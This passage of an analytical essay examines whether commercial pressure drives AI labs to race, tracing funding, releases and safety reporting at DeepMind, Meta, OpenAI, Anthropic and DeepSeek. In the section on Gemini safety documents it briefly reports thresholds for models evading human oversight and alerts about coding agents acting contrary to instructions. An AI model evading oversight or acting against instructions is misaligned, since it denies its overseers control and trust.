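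Even the revenue came mostly from Google. Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) attributes the 2019 jump in revenue largely to DeepMind's research and development work for its owner. In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, about £44 million, after its revenue roughly tripled. But a profit on sales to a parent company is weak evidence of what outsiders would pay.

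The parent formally promised to keep funding DeepMind for at least a year after the approval of the 2019 accounts. UK auditors commonly ask for a commitment of about that length when a subsidiary can't support itself. Beyond that period, DeepMind's security depended on Google choosing to keep funding it.

### The failed talks on independence

DeepMind's founders wanted protection from Google as well as money. They made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never published its members' names. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

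Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead. DeepMind's managers had little to bargain with, since the lab couldn't have paid for its staff and computers without Alphabet, which had just written off more than £1 billion of the lab's debt.

Google's refusal to let go of DeepMind looks like the ordinary profit motive of an owner that had paid for years of research and wanted to keep control of the results. It was not a response to ChatGPT, which was released a year and a half later.

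### Prestige projects and unreleased chatbots

In those years DeepMind mostly picked problems whose solution would impress other scientists. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A later program, AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and DeepMind put the predictions in a free database. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Smith, writing for Sifted, a news site about European startups, describes a lab that used its parent's money and hardware but ran largely independently and was free to do research with no immediate application.

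DeepMind still competed with other labs despite that freedom. In January 2016, within about a day of DeepMind's announcement that AlphaGo had beaten a professional, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook (now Meta) was getting close to a winning Go program. Google and Facebook were both funding this work from advertising, and neither had a Go product to sell. The episode suggests that labs will compete for prestige alone, although hurrying to win at Go harms nobody.

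DeepMind's work on language models is a better test because the technology later became the industry's main product. OpenAI described its model GPT-3 in mid-2020. DeepMind had trained a larger model, Gopher, by the end of that year, but it waited another year to announce it and never released it. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow safety rules and cite evidence, and didn't release that either. DeepMind kept up with a rival's research without hurrying to release the results. In an interview with Time in January 2023, Hassabis advised against moving fast and breaking things.

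Google's advertising business, and not only the lack of revenue pressure, may have encouraged this restraint. Other researchers at Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA. In December 2022, Google's managers told staff that wrong answers would hurt the company's reputation more than a startup's. Until a rival offered a chatbot, the profit motive favoured waiting, because Google already dominated search and had a lot to lose from an unreliable chatbot and little to gain from replacing its own product.

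DeepMind also was not always careful when it had no need to earn money. From 2015 it worked with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, on Streams, an app that alerts doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, found that the hospitals had broken data-protection law, partly because they had not properly told patients that DeepMind would use their records to test the app.

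The regulator's finding was formally against the Royal Free, which was legally responsible for the data. But DeepMind also admitted mistakes, and said it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data. DeepMind may have hoped to earn money from healthcare eventually, but it faced no deadline for doing so. Enthusiasm for a useful tool and inexperience with hospitals seem to explain the shortcut better than money does. The case concerns privacy rather than dangerous AI, so it shows only that a lab can neglect necessary precautions even when it doesn't need to sell anything.

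### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google reacted within weeks:

- In December 2022 its management declared a "code red", an internal emergency.
- In February 2023 it announced a chatbot, Bard. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.
- In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis.
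- In December 2023 it launched Gemini, the family of models that the merged lab had built for Google's products.

The merged lab also became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to get more approvals before publishing. In 2017 Google's researchers had openly published the transformer, the design ChatGPT depends on. Gan's reasoning about publication implies that the embargo should make the contest between labs fiercer.

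By 2026, DeepMind was moving staff from its science projects to Gemini. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that the lab had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left. Jumper moved to an internal team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, then left for Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, said the lab had spent nine years on "grand challenges" but that "the strategy has evolved". Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* gives a milder explanation, that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task and outside scientists were already continuing the work. Both explanations could be true, since it is easier to reassign people when their project is finished.

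In August 2026 Hassabis handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, who reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted time for long-term strategy and science. Nolan's *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers said they feared losing the long-standing firewall between DeepMind and Google. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep its research autonomy.

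Nolan also writes that engineers were leaving partly to get shares in rivals that had yet to go public. A lab inside Google can pay well, but it can't offer shares in a young company that might multiply in value. So a lab without revenue pressure can still lose staff to labs whose employees expect to get rich.

### Gemini's safety documents

Google's safety reporting did not simply get worse as competition increased.

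| Model | Release | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | None at release; a short model card about three weeks later |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Model card and a separate frontier safety report the same month |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected security specialists from 30 September 2026, others from mid-October | 14-page model card and 217-page safety report in mid-October |
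| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected security specialists from late October 2026, everyone from 10 November | No model card on Google DeepMind's list in early November |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case of cutting corners on safety. Google advertised it as its most capable model yet but released it without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said the missing report broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google responded that the release was experimental, but that matters little for safety if the public can already use the model.

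Google then improved. It had published its safety framework in May 2024 and revised it twice by the time of its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and it revised the framework again in April 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse, outside testing, the model's alignment and the risk of people losing control of it. It also assesses how far Google has automated its own AI research, and finds no significant acceleration of the whole process, though AI is taking over some parts of it.

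Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks, serious help with biological weapons, or evading human oversight. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi welcomed the length of Google's report but complained that it often gave scores without enough information to interpret them. He also accused Google of switching between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

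Google announced Carbon two weeks after Argon's release. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*, Pichai wrote that Carbon "shows the pace at which we're pushing the frontier". Zvi thought Carbon largely invalidated his review of Argon's documents. Even a thorough safety report is less useful if a stronger model replaces the one it describes when outsiders have barely read the report.

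Google first released Carbon to selected cyber defenders and said it would use their feedback to refine its safeguards. It also published some safety results. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that, during coding work with Google's own teams, alerts about serious behaviour contrary to instructions fell by almost 80% compared with Argon. But *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access on 10 November, only 13 days after the first announcement. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, had no entry for Carbon in early November, when some defenders already had access. On the schedule Google followed for Argon, the card and the full report would have been due with the general release.

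Google published more about safety in 2026 than in 2025, which is the opposite of what we would expect if commercial pressure steadily reduced safety work. One reason is probably that the models had become more dangerous. Another is that in January 2026 California began requiring large developers to publish safety information. Public criticism of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release may have helped too. Laws and public criticism can apparently improve a lab's documentation even while the lab speeds up, though neither seems to have lengthened the time between Google's model releases.

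### Lost sales or a rival's release?

Google funded DeepMind both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Alphabet made about $60 billion in profit that year, so Google could have kept DeepMind as a research institute indefinitely. The lab's country and chief executive also stayed the same, which makes this before-and-after comparison cleaner than most.

Lost sales can't have started the change either. Google's search revenue was about 2% lower in the last quarter of 2022 than a year earlier, but advertisers were cutting their budgets overall, and ChatGPT was available for only one month of that quarter. Google's code red came before anyone could have known whether chatbots would take customers from search. A rival's release changed Google's conduct, most likely because it made future losses easy to imagine.

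This is roughly what the structural version of the profit-motive explanation predicts. DeepMind was slow to release language models before there was a market for them and hurried once there was one, though it never needed the income itself. Its parent's advertising business protected it from the market until a product appeared that threatened advertising, and then became a reason to hurry. On the day Google announced Carbon in October 2026, Alphabet also reported weak growth in search advertising, and its shares fell by almost 10% in after-hours trading.

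Embarrassment probably played a part in Google's response, as someone who thinks labs race for glory could argue. Google had invented the underlying technology, and a much smaller company had become famous for it. But embarrassment doesn't explain the form of the response very well. Google already had comparable chatbots and plenty of scientific credit, and it responded by building a product and reorganising its research to supply more products.

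The market seems to have determined what DeepMind released and when, but DeepMind was already competing before the market existed. It trained Gopher within about half a year of OpenAI's GPT-3, when neither lab had much of a business in language models. DeepMind's existence had also prompted the founding of OpenAI, whose donors did not want Google to develop AGI alone.

Google also owns part of a rival. It has announced plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, $30 billion of it dependent on Anthropic meeting performance milestones, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this should reduce Google's enmity, because Google would share in Anthropic's success. Yet Engadget describes Google's AI division as under serious pressure to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The stake may be too small to change Google's incentives,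 since a shareholder gets only part of the profit and none of the control. Google's managers may also want to win for reasons that a share of Anthropic's profit wouldn't satisfy.

### Meta: racing on advertising money

Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising. It founded a research lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the lab published most of its work. From 2023 Meta released its Llama language models with open weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could afford to give its models away partly because selling access to them was not its business model.

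Meta also has unusually little investor pressure. Zuckerberg's special shares give him roughly 60% of the votes, so other shareholders can't overrule him, though they can sell their shares. If labs raced because they needed sales or had impatient investors, Meta should have been one of the companies least likely to race.

Meta was one of the most frantic competitors in the AI race. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta had entered a different version in a public chatbot ranking from the one it released. Two months later, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also recruited researchers from rivals with very large pay offers.

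Zuckerberg said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence arrived sooner than expected, he said, a company that had done so would be badly placed for what he considered the most important technology in history. He contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which depended on continuing to raise money.

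Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Its shares had fallen by about 11% in a day in October 2025 after it announced plans to spend still more, but Zuckerberg carried on. In this case investor pressure worked against racing, and being free from it let him go faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe this danger of extra resources.

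Profit may still have mattered. Zuckerberg owns a large part of Meta and presumably expects AI to make it more valuable, and better AI already helps the company target advertisements. But he talks mostly about the danger of missing a new technology, a fear that could come from the profit motive, ambition or both. Meta's conduct is therefore evidence that labs can race without revenue pressure, but much weaker evidence on whether they would race without a profit motive.

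Meta's safety record also gives little support to the idea that a lab will be careful if it doesn't need sales. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages. It was not selling those chatbots, but it wanted people to spend time with them because an advertising company eventually makes money from that time.

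In September 2026, as other AI executives were calling for a slower pace, Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his argument that careless labs would fall behind, because companies would face serious legal and financial consequences if their AI caused harm, and users would abandon systems that didn't act as they intended. This is almost the reverse of the profit-motive explanation for racing. He also said that Meta used most of its computing power to serve users rather than to advance its own internal systems, and described this as the safer approach.

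His example was Muse, Meta's newer AI system, which he said the company had delayed by several months for safety testing and security reviews. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* adds that Meta delayed it without asking its rivals to slow down. Zuckerberg thought a lab with an unsafe model should hold it back instead of waiting for a collective agreement.

Users can punish a lab whose chatbot leaks their data or ignores their instructions, but they can't easily punish it for a small chance of catastrophe that falls mostly on other people. A lab that acts alone also achieves less than Zuckerberg suggests, since in Gan's model most of the reduction in risk comes only when a common rule binds every lab.

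The Muse delay counts in Meta's favour, if Zuckerberg described it accurately. A company funded by advertising loses less money by postponing a model than one that needs the model's revenue, so labs without revenue pressure ought to show this kind of restraint more often. But OpenAI also withdrew a model that autumn, with far more income at stake. And Meta had been behind its rivals in 2025, so it may have needed some of those months to make Muse good enough to release.

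## Paid for by donors and early backers: OpenAI and Anthropic before their products

Donations funded OpenAI from late 2015 until 2019, and Anthropic's first investors funded it from 2021 until early 2023. Both labs later sold products to millions of people, so each lab's early years can be compared with its later ones. Donors don't expect their money back, so early OpenAI was also largely free of investor pressure.

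### The wish to beat Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the staff could earn what they might at a startup. The email is in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection drawn from public records.

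Google had bought DeepMind sixteen months earlier, and Altman wanted a rival to it. He mentioned money only as a way to attract researchers.

The competition began before OpenAI had done any research. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. In February 2016 Musk told fellow co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year. He wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months so that talented people would take notice.

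OpenAI (2024) published that exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a reply to Musk's lawsuit against it. The company chose the emails, so the selection presumably favours its side. But the founders' emails, written years before the lawsuit, are still better evidence of their motives than what either side says now.

On this evidence, OpenAI was racing from the start, with no product or customers. Its founders did think about safety. Altman told Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. But they didn't see safety as a reason to go slowly, since they thought Google would go ahead anyway.

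### A billion dollars announced, $137 million received

Altman and Brockman initially planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would make the lab look hopeless next to its competitors, so he suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the lab received less than $45 million in donations from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

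OpenAI's later post about its plans to restructure, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024), gives the total as $137 million in cash, about a seventh of the announced sum. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* reports $133.2 million through 2021, based on tax filings. OpenAI also received computing credits and discounts, including at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses, even though its founders wanted to beat Google.

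Before it had customers, OpenAI had to keep the support of donors such as Musk. In 2017, during an argument over who would control the lab, he stopped his quarterly donations, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries. Altman later testified that the lab had been running "on a shoestring". In 2018 it raised just under $50 million, half of its goal, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's running coverage of the trial.

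Musk used this influence to push the lab to move faster. In January 2018, he told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed immediate and dramatic action. He pushed as hard as almost any investor could have, though he was a donor with no shares in the lab.

### The cost of keeping up

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why a small lab could no longer keep pace. Google had always been able to run more experiments than anyone else, but this wasn't much of an advantage while each experiment had to fit on one machine. Researchers had now learned to link hundreds of processors and run a single experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that a competitive lab needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times the size that had been enough before.

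A month later he listed what OpenAI needed:

- The best AI results in the field every year.
- An increase from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, for about $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year.
- Growth from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020.
- An "overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to a chip startup's designs.

Donations could pay for the 5,000 GPUs, but Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially and thought AGI might require almost $10 billion of it. That summer he, Brockman and Musk agreed that OpenAI should become a for-profit company. Musk also forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, calling it perhaps "another reason to change course".

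They couldn't agree on who would run the company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", whether under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or Musk.

In the same message they admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. They hadn't challenged Musk over control because they thought their own shares were good enough. So the profit motive did influence the nonprofit's founders, at least once they had begun to discuss turning it into a company. OpenAI therefore doesn't cleanly refute the necessary-cause version, on which labs wouldn't race without the profit motive. It is still strong evidence against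 that version, because the founders had been trying to beat Google for nearly two years by then, and only the offer of startup-like pay suggests that any of them had money in mind at the beginning.

OpenAI could probably have survived as a nonprofit at its existing size. It spent $51 million in 2018, according to tax filings cited by Fortune (2026), close to what it raised that year. That December, Altman told Musk that the lab should have enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. Musk replied that even several hundred million dollars would be too little to matter against Google, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

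So OpenAI turned to investors because it wanted to keep up with Google, not because it was about to close. The profit-motive explanation usually reverses this order, with pressure for profit causing labs to race.

### A promise to stop, and a model released in stages

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. In it, OpenAI said it feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

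In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a promise amounts to setting enmity to zero, and teams with no enmity take every precaution. But the promise covered only rivals OpenAI judged to share its values, and OpenAI had been founded out of distrust of the leading rival. Nobody could enforce the promise either. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying on the "cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough. A lab could keep both promises by racing until a suitable rival was about two years from success.

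Reputation mattered too. Brockman had written to Musk that January that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". He thought that to keep it, the lab should try to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and refuse to destroy the world in a close race. He also believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years, which would mean there was little conflict between going fast and being careful.

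OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Euronews (2026) noted that they don't mention stepping aside for another project. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* reports that they do anticipate periods in which OpenAI would work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment than stepping aside, but perhaps more believable from a company whose shareholders would lose a lot of money if it stopped competing.

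OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the best-known example of restraint from its early years. In February 2019 it described this language model, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion, to produce spam, fake news and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers at Brown University had published their own copy.

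The delay brought OpenAI attention, and some critics dismissed it as a publicity stunt. But the lab also spent those months studying misuse with outside researchers, which is roughly what a cautious lab would do. In 2026 OpenAI called its original worries misplaced, but said the episode led to its later strategy of releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them.

OpenAI lost very little by the delay, because it had no product that depended on GPT-2 and no competitor was selling anything similar. OpenAI also never published the weights of GPT-3, the next model, but it sold access to that model, so keeping the weights secret protected its business as well as the public. From then on, it is much harder to tell how much of its caution about weights was about safety.

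### From capped returns to ordinary shares

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The company raised over $100 million, and then Microsoft invested $1 billion. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) gives Microsoft's limit as 100 times its initial investment, or $100 billion. A limit that high gives an investor nearly as much reason to want success as no limit would. But Microsoft didn't get a seat on the nonprofit's board, and Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

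Revenue pressure followed within about a year. OpenAI wrote in its post on restructuring that by 2020 it had to show its technology could earn money before AGI to raise more capital, so it built its first product. The pressure to sell therefore came from investors, whom OpenAI had turned to so it could keep up with Google.

| Period | Who paid OpenAI | What they could get back | Main releases |
|---|---|---|---|
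| Late 2015 to early 2019 | Donors | Nothing | Papers, research software, game-playing programs |
| 2019 | Investors, mainly Microsoft | Capped profits | GPT-2, in stages |
| 2020 to October 2025 | Investors and customers | Capped profits | Paid access to GPT-3, then ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Since October 2025 | Shareholders and customers | Uncapped profits | Later GPT models |

OpenAI's numbered models don't clearly show it going faster from 2020, as it should have if sales speed a lab up. GPT-2 came eight months after the first GPT, GPT-3 about 16 months after that, and GPT-4 almost three years later. OpenAI also spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, not much less than the nine months it took over GPT-2. The gaps understate its pace, since it released a coding model, image generators and ChatGPT between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each new model also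 needed far more computing power than the last. Still, the record doesn't show OpenAI changing from a careful nonprofit into a reckless company as soon as it had something to sell.

OpenAI later dropped its cap on profits because of competition. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless it turned into a more conventional company. That December it proposed that a public benefit corporation, which must weigh other interests alongside its shareholders', run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still removed the cap. It explained that the cap had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate. With several strong labs to choose from, investors presumably had less reason to accept limited returns from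 one of them.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* puts Microsoft's share at about 27%.

On paper, the Foundation can still stop the company from releasing a model, as the *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain acknowledges. But most of the people who would have to use that power also have duties to the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had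 agreed with California.

### What the 2026 trial settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had broken its promise to remain a nonprofit. He asked for up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk announced an appeal.

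The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its donors, because the jury answered questions only about the time limit. The three cutoff dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, and all precede ChatGPT. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that jurors thought any harm to Musk had come before those dates. The finding fits the view that OpenAI's commercial turn began before the mass market for chatbots, although the jury wasn't asked why OpenAI changed.

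OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The emails from 2017 and 2018, including Musk's own, support this explanation, though a company accused of greed would naturally prefer it.

### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had led the training of GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company raised about $124 million that year and $580 million in 2022. Most of the 2022 money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and people connected to it. Several early backers were worried about AI risk, but they invested rather than donated, so they owned shares and could hope to make money.

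Anthropic's founders had a reason other than sales to build large models. The lab's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, a safety lab far behind the frontier would be studying the wrong systems. Anthropic admitted that this forced a difficult trade-off, because its research might speed up the technology it was worried about.

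For a while, Anthropic kept its best work private. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. The only account of this decision comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check how good the early model was. But nobody disputes that Anthropic had a chatbot well before ChatGPT came out and let OpenAI release first. By waiting, it probably gave up a great deal of money and fame.

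In the months after ChatGPT came out, Anthropic gave a few partners access to Claude. It released the chatbot more widely on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. While Claude was ahead of everything on the market, releasing it might have started or intensified a race. After ChatGPT came out, holding Claude back did much less good. On this reading, the release of ChatGPT determined when Anthropic released Claude.

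Other people suspected that Anthropic needed money. In *Anthropic*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, one reader objected that releasing Claude would only intensify the race, and asked the lab to say so if the release was meant to fund research. Another recalled that limited access to Claude began about two months after FTX went bankrupt and a month before Google invested $300 million.

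FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the dates alone can't separate the two explanations. The bankruptcy probably ended Anthropic's hopes of more money from its largest backer, but Anthropic kept what FTX had already paid. Anthropic had raised about $700 million in under two years, and a new chatbot could hardly have earned that much in a few months. If Anthropic had badly wanted customers, the best time to release Claude was the summer of 2022, when it wouldn't have had to compete with ChatGPT.

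One weakness of that argument is that nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how many people would want a chatbot. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic no longer had its main reason for holding Claude back, and investors and customers could see what such a product might be worth. Anthropic's need for money may have become a reason to release Claude only because OpenAI had released ChatGPT first. ChatGPT's release explains the timing better, while the need to pay for larger models helps explain why Anthropic made Claude a business and not just a research tool for outsiders to try.

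In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion over two years. Anthropic made its case to investors partly by predicting that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. In its March essay, it had warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems.

Anthropic's later releases show less of the earlier restraint. It waited most of a year to release the first Claude but released the second four months after the first. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader recalled an employee saying the lab wanted to be near the front in capabilities but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. But in March 2024 Anthropic advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals on most common tests. It had customers by then,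 which would help explain the change under the contributing-cause version, but it also had competitors releasing models every few months.

### Why OpenAI went first

By the autumn of 2022, Google, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all had chatbots they could have released. OpenAI, the only one of the four that already depended on selling access to language models, released first. This is some of the best evidence for the view that profit is a contributing cause of racing, because the labs with no need for revenue held back.

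But OpenAI may have hurried for reasons other than sales. ChatGPT was free, and OpenAI called it a research preview. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had planned to wait for GPT-4, but released a chatbot based on an older model within weeks of hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on one. If the report is right, OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to get ahead of Anthropic, which was holding its own chatbot back to avoid starting a race.

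Secrecy may have undermined Anthropic's restraint, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic kept Claude private and did not publicly explain why until March 2023, so OpenAI could not know whether Anthropic was waiting out of caution or about to launch.

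## Paid for by its founder's hedge fund: DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng named his new AI lab DeepSeek in May 2023, two months after Anthropic released Claude. DeepSeek could have competed for a chatbot market that did not exist in OpenAI's early years. For three years it left most of that market to others, while Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid its bills.

### Ten thousand chips before there was a product

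High-Flyer trades shares using machine learning. Liang, who had studied AI at university, started it with two classmates, and by 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang, describes how the fund acquired more computing power than its business needed. In 2019 High-Flyer founded an AI company and built a cluster of 1,100 GPUs for about 200 million yuan. Two years later it put 1 billion yuan into a second cluster with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2023 at most five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs.

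Liang told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few cards. He compared his chip purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. Founders like to describe their motives this way, but Liang's account is more believable because he bought the chips more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people expected to make money from language models.

When DeepSeek started, Liang said that High-Flyer had an adequate research budget and could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

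DeepSeek did not set out to reject outside capital, though Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* describes a years-long strategy of doing so. Liang was talking to possible funders in 2023, but he found venture capitalists wary of a lab that put research first, because they wanted products soon and would eventually need to sell their stakes. He first said that he had no plans to raise money in the short term in July 2024, after the V2 model had made DeepSeek known. Ordinary investors would apparently have brought the pressure that the profit-motive explanation describes, and DeepSeek avoided it partly because they weren't interested.

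Liang held nearly 90% of the company before the funding round of June 2026, according to Mint. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) gives his stake after the round as 81.65%, based on company filings. The two figures are consistent if, for example, he started with about 88% and bought two-fifths of the new shares, which would have left him with roughly 82%. During the High-Flyer years, no other owner could have forced him to sell more or release sooner.

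### What Liang said he wanted

"If we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't," Liang told Yu in 2023. He suspected that human thinking is mostly a process of language and that human-like AI might therefore come out of language models. He wanted to test this.

A year later, in the interview that ChinaTalk translated, he talked more about China, saying that "Chinese AI can't be in the position of following forever". He thought Chinese companies had spent thirty years waiting for others to invent things and then making money from applications. He wanted DeepSeek to reach the technical frontier and contribute to it, though he spoke more of joining the leading labs than of beating them. On prices, he said, "we don't subsidize nor make exorbitant profits".

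The fullest account of Liang's thinking comes from an almost four-hour talk to investors on 20 May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site that published it, warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Li and Wen (2026), reporters at National Business Daily, checked the transcript with an institutional investor in DeepSeek, and the investor vouched for it.

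Liang told the investors that restraint was strategic because a lab that held back was more likely to reach AGI, and that anyone who tried to keep the profits of something as big as AI would lose in the end. He called the consumer market of 2025 and the business market of 2026 sesame seeds compared with the watermelons further ahead, and said that full commercialization was very far off.

Liang may simply be a patient capitalist who gives up small profits now for larger ones later. He also said that none of the first few dozen employees had come to get rich, and that other temptations appeared only once the stakes became large. That seems plausible for 2023, when he could hardly find an investor. It is harder to judge in 2026, when Bloomberg put his fortune at $55 billion, the largest of any founder of an AI model company.

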